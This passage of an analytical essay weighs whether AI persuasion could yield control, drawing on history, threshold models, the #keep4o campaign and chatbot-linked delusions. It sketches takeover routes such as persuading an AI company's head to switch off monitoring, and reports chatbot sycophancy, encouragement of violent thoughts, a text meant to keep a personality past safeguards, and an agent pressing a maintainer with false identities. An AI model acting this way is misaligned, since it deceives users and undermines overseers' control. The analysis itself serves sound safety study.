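People she persuades with reasons may also follow those reasons rather than her. If she convinced the chief engineer that the wall must go on her chosen stretch because that would keep the town safe, he will want to move it when he finds the peat. The better she explained the aim, the more confidently he will change the plan. That helps her if she wanted a safe town, but not if she wanted the wall on that particular stretch.

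The agent keeps hearing from his colleagues, his wife and the persuader's rivals. Most of the effect of a single chatbot conversation faded within months, so an agent the persuader leaves alone for a year may need persuading again.

Constant contact might solve several of these problems. An AI system that talked to every agent each evening could notice a doubt on the day it arose and answer whatever a rival had said. It could also read the contractor's invoices for clay. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) found that control loss doesn't limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when someone is monitoring them, but may limit it if they can. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this result and cite a later paper that they say refutes it mathematically.

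Whoever is right about the model, people must either agree to surveillance or be unable to avoid it, and a persuader who can impose it already has a good deal of power. Surveillance also reveals only what a camera or a computer can record, so cheap surveillance would probably help most with work that people do on screens, and less with checking clay buried under three metres of earth.

### Leverage without steering

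A persuader might hope to avoid managing all these people by finding the few whose choices decide the outcome. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) devised a model of riots in which one person can determine whether a riot spreads.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, each person has a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must join before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window without waiting for anybody. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins, followed by the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would riot alone, because everyone else would be waiting for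 at least two rioters.

A persuader who made that one person slightly more cautious would have kept 99 people out of a riot. But she would need to know whom to talk to, and the two crowds look almost identical, with average thresholds of 49.50 and 49.51. If each person's threshold were instead a random whole number from 0 to 99, the whole crowd would riot only 2.7% of the time (exactly 101⁹⁹/100¹⁰⁰), and 37% of the time nobody would start.

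She could make up for her ignorance by persuading everybody a little. If she lowered every threshold in a random crowd by ten, the chance that all 100 rioted would rise from 2.7% to about 92%. But she would have to reach everyone in the square, which takes far more persuasion than changing one person's mind, and she still couldn't choose which buildings the rioters burned.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that skill at processing information brings smaller gains as a plan gets longer and involves more people, because beyond some point even the best forecaster does no better than a rule of thumb. They cite the Swedish army's entrance tests, on which doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6.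 If leading a company or a country depended mainly on this kind of ability, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

The Swedish scores are fairly weak evidence. Medical schools select people who do well in exams, while voters and company boards also look for other things. Differences among humans also may not tell us much about a system far outside the human range. One reader pointed out that an AI system needs to find only one long plan that works, but it would have to recognise that plan in advance, and Barak and Edelman doubt that it could.

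In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson trace the problem to chaos, the rapid growth of small errors that may also make a single brain hard to predict. Weather simulations are good for a few days, but after about ten days they are less accurate than assuming the usual weather. Averages stay predictable in the simpler chaotic systems but change unpredictably in others, which may include politics.

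Forecasts about AI give a small example of how hard social prediction is. In a 2021 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo described what he expected by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that his technical predictions were remarkably accurate, but that his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded. One essay can't prove much, and Narayanan and Kapoor have a stake in the question.

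Narayanan and Kapoor also defend their claim that AI won't do much better than trained human teams at forecasting geopolitical events. The writer Scott Alexander had objected that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there is little reason to think people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they meant people with training and computers, whose abilities keep improving. They also think that huge amounts of calculation, which help in chess, add little to forecasting.

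Steering doesn't always require foresight, however. As one reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay pointed out, a good pinball player keeps the ball where she can still hit it, without predicting its whole path. A persuader could similarly watch events and talk to anyone who strayed from her plan. She could also collect money and allies, which are useful in almost any future.

A simple model gives the conditions under which this works. Suppose the error in a plan doubles every month if nobody corrects it, and the persuader can remove a fraction c of it each time she checks. If she checks monthly, the error shrinks from one check to the next when

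2 × (1 − c) < 1,

so she must remove more than half of it each time. If she can check only every three months, the error grows eightfold in between, and she must remove more than seven eighths. New errors will keep arriving, but as long as she meets this condition they won't build up.

This is a good reply to the fourth premise if the persuader stays in touch, can see what has gone wrong and can fix most of it. If she loses contact, the errors start growing again. Other people also make corrections, often from closer by. Another reader of the essay observed that people who get feedback faster can undo a small intervention with much less intelligence than it took to plan. The town's officials will hear about a strike on the morning it begins, and may settle it their own way within hours.

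### Other people adapt

Some people who doubt that persuasion could bring lasting power compare power to an efficient market, where traders have already bought every obvious bargain and nobody can expect to get rich by looking for one. If persuasion were an easy route to power, they argue, ambitious people would already be using it, and anyone who found a new technique would soon face imitators and suspicious listeners. People can become wary as soon as they hear what happened to a neighbour, whereas a flaw in a computer program remains until somebody fixes it.

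Wariness could greatly limit a technique's total effect. If a new technique wins 1,000 converts in its first month, and growing suspicion halves the number of new converts each month after that, it will never win more than 2,000 in total.

Critics answer that revolutions happen quite often, and that several dictators kept power until they died even though many people had good reasons to remove them. Markets are efficient because traders of similar ability compete with each other. A trader who could see next week's prices would make money in any market, and a system far more persuasive than all its rivals might have a comparable advantage. The comparison with markets also leaves out speed. In the example above, half of the converts arrive in the first month, so a persuader who needs only 1,000 has them before most people grow suspicious.

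The efficient-market claim is more convincing if many people have equally good AI persuaders. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a future in which much better adverts soon meet much better "immune responses", and incredible virtual prosecutors face incredible virtual defence lawyers. But the best persuaders need expensive machinery, and a few companies might keep them for themselves.

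Grace argues that individual intelligence explains less about power than people assume. A genius in the stone age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The modern person has more power because he can draw on what a whole society has built. How much he can draw on depends on his role, such as whether anyone employs him or listens to him, and people could refuse to give AI systems such roles. Grace adds that people with an IQ of 130 apparently earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average.

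That comparison has the same weakness as the Swedish test scores. Grace answers that people differ enormously at some mental tasks, such as chess, so if intelligence mattered far more than money or allies, we should see the effect among humans too. Her point is fair for intelligence in general but applies less to persuasion, because she lists social standing and allies as alternatives to intelligence, and a persuader can win both by talking.

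In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power to change the world around it. They say in their later guide that many limits on this power are, and should be, outside the system, so it can't escape them by improving its own design. For example, a company can make its model much better at drafting contracts without giving it authority to sign them.

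The distinction is useful, but it fits persuasion less well than most abilities. Getting better at chess won't win a program a seat on a company board, but getting better at persuasion might, because the external limits consist largely of rules that people have agreed to keep. Grace describes a world in which AI systems own nothing, can't vote and are generally distrusted, yet there is a constant risk that people will willingly hand them power because they plead so movingly. Whether a persuader could get past the rules would depend on how many people had to agree, and how soon the others objected.

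### A preacher in Florence

Girolamo Savonarola, a Dominican friar, came about as close as anyone to leading a city by preaching. He had warned Florence that God would send a scourge, and in 1494 a French army under Charles VIII crossed the Alps. The ruling Medici family fled. Savonarola helped persuade the king to leave the city in peace, and thousands of people crowded into the cathedral to hear him. He held no political office, but he successfully pressed for a Great Council of some 3,000 citizens. In 1497 his followers burned wigs, mirrors and playing cards on a bonfire. In May 1498 the government hanged him and burned his body.

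Some of Savonarola's difficulties came from people he couldn't control. He had promised that Florence would recover Pisa, which had broken away in 1494. Charles agreed to return Pisa's fortress to Florence, but the French commander there disobeyed him and handed it to the Pisans. Savonarola had also campaigned for a law that gave people condemned for political crimes a right of appeal. In August 1497 his own allies denied that right to five men convicted of plotting for the Medici, and the men were executed within hours. Machiavelli thought that Savonarola's failure to condemn this badly damaged his reputation.

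Florence also chose a new government, the Signoria, every two months, so twenty of them held office between January 1495 and April 1498. If each had an independent 90% chance of tolerating Savonarola, the chance that all twenty would tolerate him was only 12%. He survived some unfriendly ones, but by the last of them he had a more dangerous enemy in Pope Alexander VI, who had excommunicated him in 1497 and was now threatening Florence with penalties that would hurt its merchants.

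A trial by fire that Savonarola hadn't planned led to his downfall. A Franciscan offered to walk through the flames to disprove his claims, and Domenico da Pescia, one of Savonarola's most devoted friars, eagerly accepted the challenge, though Savonarola himself was reluctant. On 7 April a crowd waited for hours while the two sides argued about what Domenico could carry into the fire. Then it rained, and the authorities called the trial off. Many people felt cheated. The next day a mob attacked Savonarola's convent, and the government arrested him that night.

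Machiavelli, who had heard Savonarola preach, concluded in *The Prince* that it is easy to persuade people of something but hard to keep them persuaded, so a prophet needs the means to compel them once they stop believing. Savonarola's career fits that rather well, but he was chosen as an example because he fell, and some of what he had argued for survived him. Enough citizens wanted the Great Council for their own reasons that it lasted without him until 1512, when Spanish troops helped restore the Medici.

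Unlike Savonarola, John Calvin kept his influence. He too was a preacher without political office, and Geneva expelled him in 1538, but the city invited him back in 1541 and he remained its leading religious figure until he died in 1564. His skill as a preacher and writer surely helped. So did the Consistory, a church court that summoned people to answer for their conduct, and the defeat of his main political opponents in 1555, after which some of them fled and others were executed. Savonarola's moral campaign, by contrast, had relied heavily on bands of boys who went door to door asking for people's playing cards.

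## When persuading a few people might be enough

Calvin didn't have to persuade everyone in Geneva, because the magistrates and a church court could deal with people who disagreed with him. A persuader might similarly avoid many of the problems of persuading a whole population by winning over a few people who already have power, or by combining persuasion with money, technical skill or force.

### The person at the top

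An AI system would gain a great deal by winning over just one person if that person ran a leading AI company. The company's models write software that other organisations run, so a flaw hidden in that software could let the system into their computers. Hundreds of millions of people may talk to the company's chatbot, and the company's staff already follow the head's orders. A head of government also commands police and soldiers. The system would get the attention of an AI company's head much more easily than that of voters, since the head probably talks to the company's newest system quite often.

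This listener might also be easier to persuade than most. People who run AI companies tend to expect AI to turn out well, and nearly everyone thinks well of things they helped to make. Suppose the head of a company thinks there is a 70% chance that a new system is safe to trust with wide powers, and will grant those powers if his estimate reaches 90%. By the limit for rational listeners, an unsafe system could convince him at most 26% of the time (0.7/0.3 × 0.1/0.9). A head of security who starts at 20% and has the same threshold would be wrongly convinced at most 2.8% of the time, and this lower limit applies if both must agree. Raising the head's threshold to 95% would only cut his limit to 12%, so giving one sceptic a veto protects the company much better than making the head slightly more careful.

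Real office-holders depend on other people's agreement. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days he was on his way back. Someone who had persuaded only Altman or only the board would have lost control of the company at some point in those five days. Courts are a slower check. According to OpenAI, a California court has combined a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding.

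Rasputin, a Siberian peasant with no office, shows how much influence an outsider can gain through one powerful couple, and how little of it may last. In 1915 the tsar left to command the army, and the tsarina, who took a large part in politics while he was away, passed on Rasputin's opinions of ministers. Her support and Rasputin's helped Boris Stürmer become prime minister early in 1916 and Alexander Protopopov take over the interior ministry that September. But the tsar had gone to war in 1914 even though Rasputin begged him not to, and Stürmer fell within ten months, after fierce attacks in parliament. In December 1916 Rasputin was murdered by monarchists who hoped to save the throne from him. His influence had helped to discredit the government it depended on, and the monarchy fell less than three months after his death.

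A similar scandal brought down President Park Geun-hye of South Korea. Her old friend Choi Soon-sil held no office, but she edited Park's speeches, and large companies gave nearly $70 million to two foundations linked to Choi. In October 2016 journalists found drafts of the speeches on a tablet. Huge crowds protested, parliament impeached Park in December, and the Constitutional Court removed her the following March. Choi's family had been close to Park for about forty years, so an AI system would be unlikely to gain similar influence quickly.

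We know about Rasputin and Choi because other people found out about them. An adviser who asked for little and never attracted attention wouldn't appear in the history books. These cases are therefore better evidence about what happens once such influence is discovered than about how often it stays hidden.

Persuading the person at the top is most dangerous when a single decision would be hard to reverse. Running a country for years takes many orders, any of which might lead somebody to step in, whereas switching off the monitoring of an AI system might take only one.

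The protection also weakens if AI systems replace the people who provide it. If an AI system does most of a company's work and writes the reports its board relies on, the board has fewer ways to notice that something is wrong, and there are fewer employees who can threaten to leave.

### Users who wanted their chatbot back

People who hold no office already have long-running relationships with chatbots, and some become very attached to them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, for most users. Within hours people were posting petitions under the hashtag #keep4o, and one student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the campaign's first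 nine days. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model and 13% a practical dependence on it. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they may not be representative of ordinary users.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. In a sense, this happened with GPT-4o, but there is no good evidence that the model planned or directed the campaign to keep it. Customers can win back a product without the product persuading them to complain, as they did in 1985, when Coca-Cola agreed to bring back its original recipe after 79 days of complaints. It was also easy for OpenAI to give in, since it still had the model and could offer it to paying users.

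The campaign failed when OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. More than 20,000 people signed a petition and some users wrote to investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, but the company went ahead. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from the campaign between August 2025 and March 2026, so it doesn't seem to have failed for lack of persistence.

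Some supporters were still campaigning in October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. One had asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, so that other people could run it. That demand would matter more than any other if a model really were trying to survive, because a company can't recall weights once people have copied them.

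The users did win a delay of about six months, which could be valuable to a system that needed time. OpenAI also says their feedback shaped the personality of later models. People's attachment to one model can therefore influence its successors, even if neither the model nor its users intended that.

### Delusions after long conversations

Some users have come to much stranger conclusions after talking to chatbots for a long time. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), and about a fifth misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Conversations tended to go on much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or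 friendship. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged those thoughts in about a third of cases. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die, and later died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

These people's beliefs and plans differed. One tried to found a church, while another kept reworking a ritual message, which the chatbot claimed had caused "emergent behavior". A persuader with a plan would presumably have steered them towards something more useful to it. The chatbots seem more likely to have agreed with whatever each person suggested and then added to it. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism of this kind, in which a vulnerable user meets a chatbot that flatters and makes things up.

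One pattern would suit an AI system trying to preserve itself. The user with the ritual message had asked the chatbot for a text that would keep its personality intact despite the company's safeguards, and pasted it into one conversation after another. A personality that gets users to copy it will spread further than one that doesn't, even if nothing intends it to. The wider problem persists in newer systems. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested recent chatbots on conversation histories from 18 affected users, and the chatbots still showed behaviours associated with these delusions.

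It is much harder to tell whether chatbots cause psychosis. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), a chatbot seemed to support a man's delusions and contradict medical advice, but drugs had brought on his mania. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot that suggested she had supernatural powers, but she also had a fever and hadn't been sleeping. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who came to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot while his treatment was making little difference, but he already had delusions when he was referred for treatment. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of the evidence, points out that "AI-associated psychosis" isn't an established diagnosis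 and that the reports can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

The available figures suggest that such cases are rare but may be numerous in total. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Many of the first group would have had symptoms without ChatGPT, and OpenAI warns that its measurements include false alarms. Suppose that only one user in 10,000 really has symptoms of psychosis or mania, and that the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.06% of other users. It would flag about 0.07% of all users, but only about 13% of those flagged would have the symptoms.

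Danish psychiatric records give another estimate. Researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found that the reported harms were mainly worsened delusions (Aarhus University, *New research*). Patients' notes contained 181 mentions of chatbots (Futurism). Moore and colleagues report that a chatbot may have played a harmful role for 38 patients, or about 0.07% of those screened. The true figure could be much higher, since doctors don't always ask about chatbots. The records also included 32 cases in which chatbots relieved loneliness (Fortune, 2026).

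These cases are evidence that people don't always dismiss what a machine tells them. But a persuader who wanted to use such people would have the same problem as a fraudster, who can find willing victims but can't choose who they are. If one in a thousand of the 1.2 million attached users would do something seriously wrong for the chatbot, that would be 1,200 people. At the same rates, an organisation with 3,000 employees would have four or five attached users, and the chance that any of them would do it would be about 0.5%.

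A persuader that could make use of anybody might still do a lot with 1,200 people. The system wouldn't need to be brilliant at planning. Five people with different skills, who would never otherwise have met, could achieve a good deal if they all trusted the same chatbot to put them in touch and divide up the work. The GPT-4o campaign shows that users attached to a chatbot can find each other and act together, though they were pursuing something they already wanted.

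### Owning the channel

A company that runs a chatbot already has an audience, and it may influence those people without trying to. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) asked 1,912 Americans to read about the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia summaries and others read summaries by GPT-4o, all factually accurate. They then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

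People who read GPT-4o's ordinary summaries averaged 3.57, compared with 3.47 for those who read Wikipedia, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations, or 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers had the model write from a liberal viewpoint, the difference roughly doubled, and a conservative viewpoint moved readers about 0.1 the other way. The effect of the ordinary summaries is less certain than the overall result suggests, because it wasn't statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately, and a further analysis gave moderate support for no effect in each group. The comparison also can't show which source was neutral, since Wikipedia may have its own slant.

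Unintended influence can also affect purchases. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* found that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The summaries had made the reviews sound more positive.

This kind of influence isn't control, because nobody chose its direction, but an owner could choose one. In 2015 the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published five experiments on search rankings, with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. In the basic design, people researched two candidates on a mock search engine for up to 15 minutes. Everyone could open the same pages, but one group saw pages favouring one candidate at the top, another saw pages favouring his rival, and a third saw a mixture. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings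 could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more, often without the voters noticing.

That figure sounds larger than it is because it measures the growth in a candidate's support, so a rise from 50 supporters in every hundred to 60 counts as 20%. In the early experiments, Americans also had to choose between candidates for prime minister of Australia they knew almost nothing about, using only the search engine they were given. The effect was smaller in India, where participants were about to vote in a real election.

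Critics objected more strongly to Epstein's next claim, that bias in Google's results might have moved at least 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. But he had collected search results from only 95 people, of whom 21 were undecided. Google denied that it had ever re-ranked results to influence voters. Robertson led a 2023 study in *Nature* which found that people chose to read more partisan news than Google's results showed them. This finding about how people use Google's real results is compatible with the earlier experiments, which tested what a biased ranking could do.

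Even a much smaller effect could decide a close election. If 10% of 100 million voters were undecided and search rankings won over a net 5% of them, the favoured candidate would gain 500,000 votes. A search engine can reach those voters without texting them. But using a secretly slanted chatbot for eight weeks hardly changed anyone's politics, so owning a search engine or chatbot may matter most when people consult it about a question they haven't settled.

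Owners can also steer clumsily. Shu and colleagues mention that xAI's chatbot Grok produced racist and antisemitic posts after someone changed its instructions to permit "politically incorrect" claims. People noticed almost immediately. A slight change in emphasis would be much harder to spot, though the engineers who made it would know. In either case, the power comes mainly from owning the service, so a persuasive AI system without its own service would have to persuade an owner.

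### Influence that nobody directs

Persuasion could do serious damage even if nobody directed it or intended the damage. Companies, parties and religious movements could each use AI tools to test their messages, choose what their followers see, or coach a human speaker on what to say next. They would use these tools to win converts and to stop existing members from listening to outsiders. The largest groups would have the most money and data, and so the best tools. The result might be a few large, unified movements whose members were very hard to argue with. Society would then get worse at noticing and solving its problems.

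Small improvements in persuasion can matter a lot because people pass messages on. If each person who accepts a message persuades 0.95 others on average, the message reaches about 20 people for each one who starts spreading it and then dies out. A tool that makes the message 10% more persuasive raises that average to 1.045, and the message then keeps spreading until it begins to run out of people who haven't heard it. Most messages are far from this tipping point, so the same tool would usually make little difference.

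Optimists can reply that the tools will probably improve gradually, that people's defences will improve too, and that the truth may have an advantage if every side is equally well equipped. In the theory of rational listeners, competing speakers reveal the truth only if the listener hears all of them, and these tools would help groups stop people from hearing their rivals. The optimists' case seems stronger for sports betting than for politics or religion, because false beliefs more reliably lose people money in betting.

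A gradual decline in people's judgement wouldn't give anybody control. It might make events harder to steer, since crowds that ignore outsiders would also ignore a new persuader. But it could help someone who needed to persuade only the person at the top, because the voters and board members who are supposed to notice that influence would be less able to.

### Persuasion joined to other means

Persuasion can bring in money and allies, which can do things that persuasion can't. For about a decade, Elizabeth Holmes persuaded a few powerful people to back her blood-testing company, Theranos. She raised more than $700 million and filled the board with former cabinet secretaries and military leaders. But the company's machines couldn't reliably do what she claimed, and more money didn't fix them. Employees, including the grandson of one of her directors, took their concerns to regulators and a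 journalist. The company closed in 2018, and a jury later convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

Technical skill can let a persuader fake authority. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction and suspected fraud. The employee then joined a video call with AI-generated fakes of the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues, and transferred about $25 million, though this didn't give the fraudsters control of Arup. The faces and voices made the request convincing, and the employee acted on it because it seemed to come from within the firm's chain of command.

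Money reduces the need to persuade people of anything important. A courier paid to deliver a package doesn't have to share the sender's aims or even know them. Force helps to keep a result in place, as it did against Calvin's opponents. Plotters who seize a radio station also need soldiers to hold it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan has a 2% chance of working with persuasion alone, 5% with hacking alone and 40% with both. Either method alone would nearly always fail, so someone who saw the plan succeed would usually be wrong to credit only one of them. I think most control currently comes from combinations like this, so a system's persuasive skill alone is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. It also matters whether the system can spend money, break into computers or give orders to machines. A system that was extremely good at those things might hardly need to persuade anybody.

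The combination also gives defenders more than one place to intervene. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes an AI agent that used false identities to press a software maintainer to approve its code. The maintainer refused. Relying on everyone to be so careful would be unwise, but an organisation can make persuasion less useful without making its staff harder to persuade. If Arup had required a call to a number already on file before any large transfer, it would probably have kept its $25 million, however convincing the faces on the screen were.
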